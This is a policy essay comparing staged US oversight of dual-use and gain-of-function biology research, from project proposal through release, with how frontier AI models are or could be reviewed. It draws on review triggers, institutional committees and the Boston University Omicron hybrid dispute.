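# Staged oversight of dangerous AI research, from project approval to deployment

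## The stages of research and the bodies that can review them

Staged oversight means reviewing research that could cause serious harm at three points: when a team proposes it, while the work goes on, and before the team releases results or products. The United States has built such a system for biology piece by piece since the 1970s. Its later parts cover two overlapping kinds of research. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the disputed part makes pathogens more transmissible, more harmful or harder to treat.

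The same question now arises for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A model might help a user design a pathogen or break into a computer system, and it might behave in ways its developer did not intend. Biology's oversight system is older and more elaborate than any in AI, so people who want such a system for AI tend to look there first. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that decades of work on dual-use biology should inform how developers test AI models trained on biological data. How far the analogy applies to frontier models in general is less clear, and depends on which part of biology's oversight system is being compared.

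### Proposal, conduct and release

Biosecurity specialists often divide a research project into many stages. The National Academies' *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018), the proceedings of an international workshop, presents a scheme by Alta Charo of the University of Wisconsin–Madison with five phases: planning, funding, conduct, dissemination, and translation into products. Three are enough for a comparison with AI. Planning and funding can be combined because both come before anyone has committed much, and dissemination and translation can be combined because both give outsiders something they can use.

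| Stage | When | In a pathogen laboratory | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Before anyone commits money, computing power or materials | Grant application, experimental protocol | Plan for a training run: data, computing budget, purpose |
| Conduct | While the work is under way | Experiments, storage of strains | Training, experiments, use of the model inside the company |
| Release | When results or products go to outsiders | Publication, sharing of samples, products | Publication, access through an online service, download of the model |

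A reviewer of a proposal can assess only the plan and the team, and the plan may be a poor guide to the result. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) that experiments could make a virus more virulent or transmissible even if their designers did not intend it. Accident statistics are of limited help because no single repository collects reports of laboratory incidents. An AI developer can state the data and computing budget for a training run and extrapolate from its earlier models, but nobody can test the new model for dangerous abilities until it exists.

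Although reviewers know little at this stage, they have more power than at any later one. If they refuse a project, there will be no new pathogen to escape, no model to steal and no paper to suppress. Delay is also least expensive now, because the team has not yet hired staff, bred animals or booked a data centre. Mistaken refusals are a more serious drawback. Pannu and colleagues observe that scientists can do almost all biological research at minimal risk to society. A reviewer who refuses on mere suspicion will therefore probably block a good deal of harmless and useful work.

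During research, evidence starts to replace forecasts. An interim result can show that a strain spreads more easily than the team expected, and a developer can test a half-trained model. The reviewer can still stop the work, or use the milder measures that Charo listed for this stage, which are changing the experiment's design, improving security at the facility and restricting personnel. But a dangerous strain or model may already exist, and someone will have to guard or destroy it even if the work stops. Delay is also more expensive at this stage, because salaries must still be paid and expensive processors stand idle. An interruption at the wrong moment can also ruin an experiment.

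For AI, this middle stage includes internal deployment, where a company uses a model for its own work, such as coding and research, before or without releasing it to the public. Harm can therefore begin at a stage that a biologist would still call an experiment in progress, and a review held only at product launch comes too late to prevent it.

At release, a reviewer can read the finished manuscript or test the finished model, and so knows nearly as much about it as anyone can before outsiders have access. By then, review can only prevent the work from spreading. Michele Garfinkel of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) told the same National Academies workshop that publication is the last chance to catch problems, and that a dual-use issue first found in a submitted manuscript points to earlier failures of oversight. Delay at this stage can keep useful findings from public-health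 researchers, or cost a company revenue while its competitors sell. A developer that offers a model through its own online service can later withdraw it or add safeguards, but it cannot recall open weights, the model's learned parameters published for anyone to download.

As a project proceeds, its reviewers have more information but less power over it, so no stage offers the most of both. A staged system can link the reviews. An early reviewer who knows that someone will check the work later can approve a doubtful project on conditions. Without a later check, the reviewer must either refuse the project or approve it and accept the risk. Conditional approval works only if the conditions are binding and the later reviewer can see the work, and the life sciences have had trouble with both.

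### Who can review

The in-house board is the reviewer closest to the work. The NIH Guidelines, the safety rules that the National Institutes of Health attach to their grants, assign this job to Institutional Biosafety Committees and cover an institution's whole programme even if NIH funds only part of it. The federal policy of July 2026 adds an institutional review entity (IRE), a committee of at least five experts, at institutions whose research could be dangerous as the policy defines it. Such boards know the people and the equipment, and they can act at all three stages. But they belong to the organisation that wants the project to succeed. Under the DURC rules, the lead scientist also made the first judgement about whether a project was of concern, so a board could easily miss what the scientist did not flag. AI companies have comparable groups that apply the company's safety framework,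 its published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards or for a halt.

A funder can withhold money before the work begins or write conditions into the grant. In Britain, the three largest funders of life-science research, two government agencies and one private foundation, jointly require applicants to consider how others might misuse their work. In the European Union, an ethics panel reviews applications, and a security committee can review the difficult ones. Funders have no such control over teams that get their money elsewhere.

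A national board gives advice. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) was at first responsible for giving guidance on specific experiments, but a new charter in April 2012 removed that task, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). The 2026 policy creates another national board, the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), which will review individual proposals and make recommendations to the funding agency, which decides. A national board can compare projects across the country, which no university committee can do, but it depends on others to send it cases.

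A regulator, by contrast, has legal authority. The Federal Select Agent Program registers every laboratory and person with access to certain especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, and offenders face civil penalties. Unlike the funding rules, it covers private laboratories, including those run by companies. In 2023 it had 226 registered entities and 8,599 registered individuals, according to the Congressional Research Service. However, the program mainly governs the safe possession and handling of listed agents, and its statutes contain no rules on publishing results. The nearest AI counterpart is the European Union's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, though the Act exempts models used only for scientific research.

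AI companies can also hire an outside auditor to test a model or inspect safeguards. An auditor may bring a fresh perspective and skills that the developer lacks, but it sees only what the contract allows and is paid by the company it audits. When Pannu and colleagues wrote, they knew of no published third-party biosecurity assessment of any AI model trained on biological sequences or structures. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers of such models, had signed a voluntary commitment to evaluate their systems before release.

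Journals are the last bodies in line to review the research. Leading journals endorsed the review of manuscripts for dual-use material in 2003, and EMBO's journals have professional editors and an advisory board with members who understand dual-use issues. Many other journals rely on volunteer academic editors, who have less time and often know little about these issues. Authors can also post a paper online before any editor has read it. Journals have even less control over frontier AI research, because a company can publish its own technical report on the day it launches a model.

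### How the American system grew

The United States has rewritten its rules repeatedly, and the later sections refer to the versions by name.

- In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA, genetic material joined in the laboratory from different sources, at a conference described by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*.
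- In 1976 NIH issued its Guidelines for such research, which it proposed in August 2026 to replace with a policy on all biohazards, as NIH (2026) announced in a request for comment.
- The Fink report of 2004, from the National Research Council, turned attention from accidents to misuse and led the government to set up the NSABB the following year.
- In March 2012, amid a dispute over two papers on H5N1 bird flu, the government issued its first DURC policy, which told funding agencies how to oversee seven types of experiment on 15 agents and toxins.
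- The second DURC policy, of September 2014, gave duties to the universities and other institutions where the research takes place.
- In 2017 came P3CO, a framework for reviewing, before funding, research expected to create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens.
- In May 2024 the White House merged the DURC and P3CO rules into one policy, with a start date of May 6, 2025.
- Executive Order 14292, which the White House published as *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), blocked the merged policy one day before that date and ordered a replacement within 120 days.
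- The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bears the date July 20, 2026, and bars federal funding for what it defines as dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF).

The government published the new policy on July 28, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The order calling for it had set a deadline of about four months, but publication took nearly fifteen. In the meantime, researchers could not be sure which rules applied. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether the older policies still governed work that the blocked policy would have covered. Some uncertainty remains because agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own guidance. The order's suspension of funding stays in force until they have done so and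 the new review bodies exist.

Much of this policy was made in reaction to events. The controversy over the H5N1 papers preceded the first DURC policy, and a series of accidents at federal laboratories in the summer of 2014 helped bring about a funding pause that autumn. Through every revision since 2012, federal funding has remained the government's main means of control.

### Where frontier AI differs from pathogen research

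That lever is largely missing in AI, because private investors and the companies' own revenue pay for nearly all frontier development. The private share is smaller in biology. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. The federal government has not closed this gap in oversight. The 2025 order called for a strategy on research without federal funding, and a proposal for any new law it required, within 180 days. The U.S. Government's policy of July 2026 still leaves the matter to a working group, and says that stopping all DGOF research would require further action by statute. An AI oversight system copied from the biological one would therefore be weakest on privately funded work, which includes nearly all frontier development.

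Only a few companies can afford the computing power needed to train a frontier model, so a regulator would have far fewer sites to find and visit than the 226 on the select-agent register. It would also have fewer independent experts to call on, since many of the people with relevant expertise work for those companies.

AI models are harder to contain than dangerous biological strains. A laboratory works at one of four biosafety levels, each with stricter practices, equipment and building controls than the one below, and a strain stays inside unless someone removes it or it escapes. A model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy exactly, and the owner may not notice. A developer can isolate the computers that hold the files, but a model that staff use for everyday work has to be connected to some other system. Anyone who downloads a model needs only suitable hardware to run it.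 A published biological method can spread as freely as software, but using it still requires materials and laboratory skill.

Research and product are also closer together in AI than they were in early recombinant DNA work. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) reported that the new techniques had not yet found a practical application, so the scientists who discussed limits there were not holding back a product that customers were waiting to buy. At an AI company, the trained model is the experimental result and, after further training and testing, the product. A reviewer who asks for another month of tests is therefore also asking the company to delay revenue by a month, and for an in-house reviewer that company is their employer.

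Speed may be the most awkward difference for anyone who wants to apply the biological procedures to AI unchanged. The ITPRB is supposed to finish a review within 90 days where practicable, which is tolerable for a research grant that runs for several years. Frontier developers release new versions within months of one another, so a 90-day review could take up most of the interval between two models, and the reviewers might finish reviewing a model just as the company was about to replace it. Rule-making is even slower. The 2026 policy requires a review of its own provisions at least every four years, and an AI developer may go through many versions in that time.

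Fewer rules now apply where AI and biology research already overlap. A US executive order of 2023 required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data if the training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025. Pannu and colleagues note that models above the threshold existed by then. The July 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. Otherwise, its controls begin when someone proposes to make the agent in a laboratory.

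## Rules that decide which projects are reviewed

A review trigger is the rule that decides which projects must go to a review board. If it is too narrow, dangerous work goes ahead without review, and if it is too broad, the board spends its time on harmless proposals. Since 2012 American biosecurity policy has moved from a narrow trigger that was easy to apply towards a broad one that depends on judgement, and AI policy uses both kinds.

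### From listed pathogens to listed outcomes

The DURC policies of 2012 and 2014 applied only to projects that involved at least one of 15 listed agents and toxins and at least one of seven listed categories of experiment. The agents included the Ebola and smallpox viruses, highly pathogenic bird flu and anthrax, according to the government's question-and-answer page *Dual Use Research of Concern and Bird Flu*. The list did not include any coronaviruses.

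The seven categories describe what an experiment does to the organism. Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, list them as experiments that:

- make the agent or toxin more harmful;
- disrupt immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it, without clinical or agricultural justification;
- make it resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments, or harder to detect;
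- make it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
- change which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- make a host population more susceptible to it;
- generate or reconstitute an eradicated or extinct agent.

A list of pathogens is easy to apply because scientists know which organisms they work with. All 15 agents were also on the select-agent register, so the people who had to apply the seven categories were already used to assessing risks and dealing with regulators, as Godbold and colleagues point out. But a list covers only organisms that already worry someone. Godbold and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers moved a gene from *Streptococcus pyogenes*, which causes strep throat, into a harmless bacterium that cheesemakers use. Neither species was on the list, but the altered bacterium could cause disease in mice.

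The short list may have been meant as a starting point, since one stated purpose of the US government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) was to gather information for an updated policy. For pandemic risks, P3CO replaced the list in 2017 with a test of whether a pathogen was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent.

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined the two approaches. Its Category 1 kept a list but extended it to more than 100 agents and toxins, and raised the number of effects to nine. The institution or the funder also had to judge that someone could misuse the results, with little or no modification, to cause serious harm. Category 2 had no list and covered pathogens likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause at least moderate disease,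 as well as any organism that an experiment might turn into such a pathogen. The work also had to be likely to make the pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity in humans, or to involve an extinct pandemic pathogen or one already enhanced. Finally, the work had to pose a possible significant threat to public health, health systems or national security. The policy named some work that would normally fall outside Category 2, such as disease surveillance and vaccine production.

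That policy never took effect, and its 2026 replacement has no list. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the new approach as centred on the potential consequences of research. The policy applies to any biological agent, which the U.S. Government defines broadly enough to include microbes that harm only plants or spoil food. Its seven outcomes are nearly the same as those of 2012, with two notable changes. The first outcome now expressly includes the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. The second outcome no longer exempts work that has a clinical or agricultural justification, although a footnote includes an instruction to weigh the benefits of medical countermeasures against the harm.

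The 2026 policy covers a project only if the research meets the outcome condition and also "could result in significant negative societal consequences", which means substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. The policy's example for public health is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. The cheese bacterium would probably meet the outcome condition but not the one on societal consequences.

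### What the 2026 definitions leave open

The 2026 policy uses likelihood to separate forbidden research from research that needs review. If the societal condition is met, federal agencies may not fund a project that seeks or achieves one of the seven outcomes, or that has a "substantial risk" of achieving one. The policy does not define "substantial risk". A project that "could potentially result in" one of these outcomes counts as potential DGOF and goes to the ITPRB, the national board.

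It defines "has the potential" to mean that people with relevant scientific expertise "would expect this outcome to occur with a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that the outcome will happen, but one they consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely" does not count. The 2024 policy defined "reasonably anticipated" in the same words.

The defined phrase appears in the rules on which institutions need a review committee and when a scientist must halt ongoing work, but the definition of potential DGOF uses "could potentially result in" instead. Agencies will presumably treat the two phrases alike. But a strict reader could take "could potentially" to include the very unlikely outcomes that the defined phrase leaves out, and would then send many more projects to the board.

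Experts may disagree even about the seven outcomes, the more concrete half of the test. Godbold and colleagues asked three specialists, each with at least 15 years' experience in biodefence or virology, to judge 22 papers on altered viruses. All three agreed that nine papers met the criteria and that six did not, and they split on the other seven. The published table lists one paper under both a unanimous and a split verdict, so the exact count is uncertain. The real disagreement may well be larger, because the most experienced specialist wrote the first assessment and the other two responded to it. They were also judging published papers, whereas a funder has only a proposal.

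A broad trigger can also discourage safer research methods. Tuberculosis researchers often put genes from the tuberculosis bacterium into *Mycolicibacterium smegmatis*, a harmless relative that doubles in two to five hours instead of 18 to 54 and needs less strict containment. Godbold and colleagues found 62 papers in which researchers transferred genes between microbes in this way, and judged that most met the first of the seven criteria. Only the societal condition keeps such work out of the forbidden category. A scientist unsure how a reviewer will read that condition might avoid the experiment or go back to the dangerous organism.

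Searching for the term "gain of function" would be no easier. Godbold and colleagues found it in the titles or abstracts of 20,099 papers, of which only 145 appeared to concern dangerous work. Only 12 of the 62 gene-transfer papers used the term.

Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, thought the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news digest *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) worried more that the policy would be too restrictive. It called the definitions broad and warned that shutting down the research they cover would weaken the response to future outbreaks. Both concerns seem reasonable while the agencies' guidance is unfinished, because the policy's effect depends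 almost entirely on how reviewers interpret a few undefined words.

### The exemption for computational research

The 2026 policy exempts purely computational research until a proposal includes plans to make or modify the designed organism and the result would count as DGOF or potential DGOF. This boundary is defensible because a design cannot infect anyone, most biological software is harmless, and many designs would not work if someone built them. But the policy's own definition of societal harm includes an "information hazard", meaning that knowledge can be dangerous in itself. A researcher can send a dangerous design to someone whose laboratory receives no federal money, and the exemption may then never end.

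The 2024 policy encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computational work that could directly enable the design of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a novel agent, whoever funded the work, and to plan how to share the results responsibly. The 2026 policy instead has the White House science office convene a group of agencies to monitor developments involving both AI and biology.

Because design is exempt, more depends on controls that apply when someone turns a design into material. In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other technology executives and scientists signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. Unlike the funding policy, such screening would also apply to private buyers.

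### The Omicron hybrid at Boston University

A dispute in October 2022 shows how hard it can be to apply a trigger to a real experiment. Omicron had turned out milder than earlier variants of the Covid virus, and it had many mutations in its spike, the protein the virus uses to enter cells. Chen, Kenney and colleagues put Omicron's spike gene into an ancestral strain of the virus to find out whether the spike explained the mildness (*Role of spike in the pathogenic and antigenic behavior of SARS-CoV-2 BA.1*, 2022). They tested this hybrid in mice that are very sensitive to Covid. The ancestral virus killed all six mice that received it, the hybrid killed eight of ten, and Omicron killed none.

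Whether the hybrid had gained a function depends on which parent virus it is compared with. It was far more lethal than Omicron, and after two days it had produced 30 times as much infectious virus in the lungs. Boston University used the ancestral strain as its baseline and said in *NEIDL researchers refute UK article about COVID strain* that the research had made the virus less dangerous. The mouse deaths alone are weak evidence for that claim, because if the two viruses were equally deadly, both survivors would be in the hybrid group by chance more than a third of the time. The team's scores for clinical illness are better evidence, because they were significantly worse with the ancestral virus.

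However, the hybrid had gained resistance to antibodies from vaccinated people, which were about 11 times less effective against it than against an early strain of the virus, the same loss as with Omicron. In remarks quoted in CBS News' *NIH probes whether Boston University COVID experiments should have triggered review*, Lipsitch, then at Harvard, called the experiments "unquestionably" gain-of-function, but added that the term covers many harmless experiments.

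The university and its funder also disagreed about whether federal rules applied at all. The preprint credited university start-up funds and five federal grants, and NIH (2022) asked how the grants were connected to the work. Waters (2022), the university's associate provost for research, replied that the authors should not have cited three of the grants. One of those three had paid for a system for building variants of the virus, which the team first used to study a different viral protein and then reused for the hybrid. The two correctly cited grants had bought shared laboratory instruments. By Waters's account, the university had paid for the experiment itself, which used tools bought with federal money.

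Emily Erbelding, an official at the NIH institute that funds infectious-disease research, thought the Boston University team should have told the institute about the work, which the grant application had not precisely specified. She said a committee would then probably have assessed the risks and benefits, according to CIDRAP's *Lab-made SARS-CoV-2 study prompts gain-of-function questions*. NIH said it had neither reviewed nor funded the experiments and was examining whether its rules applied, The Hill reported in *NIH looking into Boston University's COVID-19 research*. However, Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that officials did not generally apply these rules to experiments that scientists thought of after receiving their grants.

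The university's biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had both approved the research. But according to CBS News, the commission had approved a protocol from March 2020. Scientists first documented Omicron in November 2021, so the original protocol cannot have mentioned this hybrid. Gillum and Vogel (2022) saw a wider problem in each institution interpreting federal policy for itself, without a standard internal procedure.

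Federal agencies were not consistent either. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration had also given mice a coronavirus with an Omicron spike, and the agency decided that P3CO did not apply because they had not set out to make the virus more potent. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Zimmer and Mueller that the need for review should depend on the likely result, whatever the researchers intended. Syra Madad, a member of the NSABB, thought that the Boston work met the criteria for P3CO review. The virologist Jesse Bloom did not consider it particularly risky, because the virus was already everywhere and had evolved far beyond the strains in the experiment. Bloom and Madad could both be right, because a project that should be reviewed may still be approved.

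The table applies each American trigger to the hybrid.

| Rule | Organisms | Further conditions | The Omicron hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DURC policies, 2012 and 2014 | 15 listed agents and toxins | One of seven effects | Not covered, because the list had no coronavirus |
| P3CO, 2017 | Pathogens likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent | Enhancement, and federal funding | Disputed on both conditions |
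| 2024 policy, never in force | Category 1: over 100 agents. Category 2: pandemic pathogens | Nine or four effects, plus a judgement of risk | Probably covered, because Category 2 named immune evasion |
| 2026 policy | Any biological agent | One of seven outcomes, plus serious societal consequences | Depends on the societal condition |

Experts could have predicted the hybrid's resistance to vaccines, because Omicron's was already known, so under the 2026 policy Bloom's argument would be the main reason to exempt the project. The ITPRB reviews only proposals for federal funds, but an institution with federal life-science funding must now evaluate all its life-science research and report annually any potential DGOF research that others paid for. A similar university-funded experiment would therefore appear in an annual report at most, and only if the university decided that it qualified. In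 2022 the university held that the hybrid work was not gain-of-function research.

### Triggers for AI models

The simplest AI trigger is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the EU's AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold ten times as high, at 10²⁶.

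A compute threshold has much the same strengths as a list of pathogens. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, so the rule can be applied to proposals. It also leaves less room for argument than "non-trivial likelihood". But compute is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less accurate as training methods improve. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would then take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, which is below both thresholds.

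Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, is another gap in rules based on training computation. It can give a model a new skill or remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. It uses a tiny fraction of the computation of the original training, so the total hardly changes even if a law counts it. If the model's weights are open, someone with no connection to the developer may do the fine-tuning. A developer can also improve a small model by training it on a large model's answers, or improve a finished model's results by letting it reason for longer over each question. Neither gain necessarily shows up in the improved model's own training total.

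General thresholds may also miss dangerous specialised models. The revoked 2023 executive order set its threshold for biological models at a hundredth of the EU's general threshold of 10²⁵ operations, on the theory that a narrow model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model below the EU threshold as a systemic risk, which helps if someone brings the model to its attention.

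Capability thresholds, which developers set in their safety frameworks, measure danger more directly than compute thresholds do. A typical one, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both used in some form, is whether a model could substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It resembles the outcome-based triggers for reviewing biology research, and it can cover a small, efficient model that a compute threshold would miss.

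The drawback is that someone must first train the model and then test it well. Testers may miss an ability that a more persistent user would find, and later fine-tuning can make their results outdated. A framework also covers only the dangers its authors thought to include. Much of the wording requires the same judgement as the 2026 biology policy, because "substantially help" is no more precise than "substantial risk". Here, though, the company that wants to release the model usually writes the threshold, chooses the tests and interprets the results.

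A federal benchmark would take some of that judgement away from the company. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order issued on June 2, directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The threshold was due by August 1, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

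Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold, but it also makes it harder for a developer to know in advance whether a model will qualify, and for outside researchers to check whether the threshold is sensible. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would not qualify. Developers take part voluntarily, so the test applies only to models they bring to the government.

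### When later reviewers depend on the first

Several imperfect reviews can catch most dangerous projects, but only if each reviewer can find what the others missed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 dangerous projects and three reviewers, who miss 30%, 50% and 40% of the projects they examine.

If all three examine every project and their mistakes are independent, the first misses 30 projects, the second misses 15 of those, and the third misses 6 of those 15. One objection is enough to stop a project, so 6% get past all three.

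Now suppose that the second and third reviewers see only what the first has flagged, and that the first can refer a project but cannot stop it. The 30 projects that the first reviewer misses go ahead with no further check. Of the 70 that move on, the second reviewer misses 35, and the third misses 14 of those 35. In total 44% slip through:

0.30 + (0.70 × 0.50 × 0.40) = 0.44

Even if the second and third reviewers were perfect, 30% would still go undetected. Halving the first reviewer's miss rate to 15% would bring the total down to 32%, slightly better than the 33.5% from halving both later reviewers' miss rates. The 6% figure is also optimistic, because reviewers with similar training who read the same project description tend to make the same mistakes.

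Systems built on self-reporting, such as the DURC policies, are close to the second case. In Boston, the funder had no chance to judge the hybrid before the experiment because the team and its university did not think they had to report it. The 2026 policy is somewhat better for proposals that seek federal money. The scientist signs an attestation, the institution attests that it is correct, and the funding agency must look for dangerous projects that both missed. The ITPRB may also audit up to a quarter of the negative attestations each year. But each of these reviewers starts from the applicant's description of the work. For research without federal funding, the government depends almost entirely on what the institution chooses to report.

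A developer that tests its own model against its own capability threshold is in effect the first reviewer. If it wrongly concludes that the model is below the threshold, it will not trigger any outside check that starts only when the threshold is crossed. The federal cyber benchmark has the same weakness while participation is voluntary. Compute thresholds are less vulnerable because a very large training run needs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The companies that supply or rent out the chips can estimate the run's size, and could notice if a developer had failed to report it.

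## Review boards inside universities and companies

The researcher's own organisation is usually the first to review a dangerous project. At an American university, a committee of colleagues does the review, and federal rules determine who sits on it and what it must check. At an AI company, a safety team does the review, sometimes overseen by a board committee, and the company writes most of the rules.

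### Biosafety committees and DURC committees

Under the current NIH Guidelines, a biosafety committee has at least five members, who together must know enough about recombinant DNA to judge the risks. At least two must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. If the institution works at either of the two highest biosafety levels, its biological safety officer also has a seat. Members may not help review a project they work on or have a financial stake in, except to answer the committee's questions.

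The lead scientist registers the project with the committee. The form describes where the DNA comes from, which organism will receive it, what the inserted genes are expected to do, and what containment the team proposes. Most work with disease-causing microbes cannot start until the committee approves it. For some lower-risk experiments, the scientist only has to notify the committee when the work starts, and the Guidelines exempt many others. A few experiments need the NIH director's approval as well as the committee's, such as giving a microbe resistance to an important drug when it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally.

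The committee sets the biosafety level and checks the laboratory, the procedures and the staff's training. It can require changes or refuse approval. After approval, it must review the work periodically, and the institution must report serious accidents and violations to NIH.

Biosafety committees judge whether a laboratory can do an experiment safely. They could properly approve a well-contained experiment even if its published results would help someone make a weapon. The DURC policy of 2014 therefore required a second kind of review, which an institution could assign to its biosafety committee, a separate committee or an outside body.

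A scientist who worked with any of the 15 listed agents had to notify the DURC committee and say whether any of the seven effects applied. The committee decided for itself whether any did, and then whether the project was DURC. If it was, the institution had 30 days to tell the funding agency and 90 days to send a draft plan for reducing the risk. The plan could change the experiment, tighten security or limit how the team communicated its results. The funding agency had to approve the plan, and the committee had to review it at least once a year.

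### Evidence on how well the committees work

Outsiders have found it hard to judge the quality of these reviews. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked biosafety committees across the United States for the minutes of recent meetings, which the NIH Guidelines required institutions to release on request. Some committees had none to send because they had not met. Others refused or blacked out much of what they sent.

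Some committees registered with NIH never met, so they could not have been doing what the Guidelines require. The Sunshine Project was looking for failures, so its findings may not be typical, and a committee that hides its minutes may still review experiments carefully. Since June 2025, NIH has required institutions to post the approved minutes of biosafety meetings on a public website, which makes it easier to spot committees that don't meet.

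Minutes show whether a committee met and what it decided, but not whether another committee would have decided the same. Usually nobody finds out, because only one institution reviews a given experiment. Medical studies with many sites used to be an exception, because each site's human-subjects board reviewed the same protocol. In 2006, Lee Green and colleagues reported the results of taking one observational study to 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky.

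Biosafety committees may well be more consistent on ordinary containment than on whether someone could misuse a result, because NIH publishes a classification of microbes by risk for them to start from. They have no such table for judging misuse. Even the three specialists who assessed altered viruses for Godbold and colleagues disagreed on about a third of the papers. A university committee may include only one member who knows the field in question, and the others will tend to defer to that person.

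### The 2026 rules for universities

The US government's July 2026 policy keeps the in-house committee, called an institutional review entity (IRE), but gives it a larger role. An institution needs an IRE if it proposes or supports federally funded life-science research with the potential for dangerous gain of function (DGOF). Its members must know enough biology to review such work and must have no conflict of interest with the research they review.

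A scientist who thinks a proposal may qualify must complete an initial risk-benefit analysis with the IRE before sending it to the funding agency. If the agency is interested, the scientist and the IRE prepare a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks, both of which go to the ITPRB, the national board. Under the U.S. Government policy, the plan's safeguards can include cybersecurity, restricted access to the laboratory, and a warning to journal publishers before the team submits a manuscript. Once the project is funded, the IRE checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan. The IRE can change the plan with the funding agency's approval.

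This gives the IRE two jobs that may conflict. It helps the scientist write the case for the project, and later monitors the project it helped to get funded. Talking early with people who know the laboratory probably improves the plan, and the national board is there to catch a case that is too favourable. But a committee that has endorsed an assessment may be slow to conclude, a year later, that the assessment was wrong.

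The membership rules are also looser in one respect than those for biosafety committees. The policy encourages institutions to include local residents and biosafety committee members on an IRE, but does not require either. An IRE could therefore consist entirely of the applicant's colleagues, as long as none has a conflict of interest, which the rules on IREs do not define. A small institution may struggle to find five people who understand the work and have no part in it. The IRE must keep records of its compliance, but the policy's rules for IREs do not mention public minutes.

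NIH is revising its rules for biosafety committees. The current Guidelines apply to genetic engineering, so a laboratory that grows an unmodified dangerous virus may not need committee review, although many institutions require it anyway. The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued on August 19, would extend the rules to all laboratory biomedical research with biohazards. These include natural microbes that cause disease in humans, toxins, prions (misfolded proteins that can transmit disease), and genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants. Like the Guidelines, the draft policy would cover research that NIH does not fund if the institution receives NIH money.

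The committees could have much more to review, though NIH also promises less paperwork for low-risk work. NIH asked the public whether committees should keep using risk groups, which rank microbes by how dangerous they are, as their starting point. Risk groups are harder to use for a modified organism because the modification may change how dangerous it is.

The agency also published draft templates for meeting minutes and incident reports. If every committee used them, an outsider could compare how committees handled similar experiments, which would begin to fill the gap in evidence on how consistently they decide. Comments closed on October 19, and the new rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version.

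### Stanford's review of AI research

University AI research seldom reaches any of these committees. Universities also have human-subjects boards, called institutional review boards in the United States, but their job is to protect the people who take part in a study. Under federal rules, they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge that research produces. A project that trains a model on existing data may have no human subjects, and many boards decline to review such projects.

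Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues set up a board at Stanford University to fill this gap, the Ethics and Society Review, and described it in *ESR* (2021). The board's power comes from its link to funding. A large AI institute at the university agreed not to release money to the winners of its grant competitions until they had completed the review.

Applicants attach a short statement to their grant proposal. In it they name the project's most serious risks to society, to groups within it and to the world, set out principles for reducing those risks, and explain how the research design applies them. For example, a team building an AI system to keep students in education might realise that the system could learn to concentrate on the students who are easiest to keep. The team could then bring in a specialist on inclusive education and test whether the system works across different groups.

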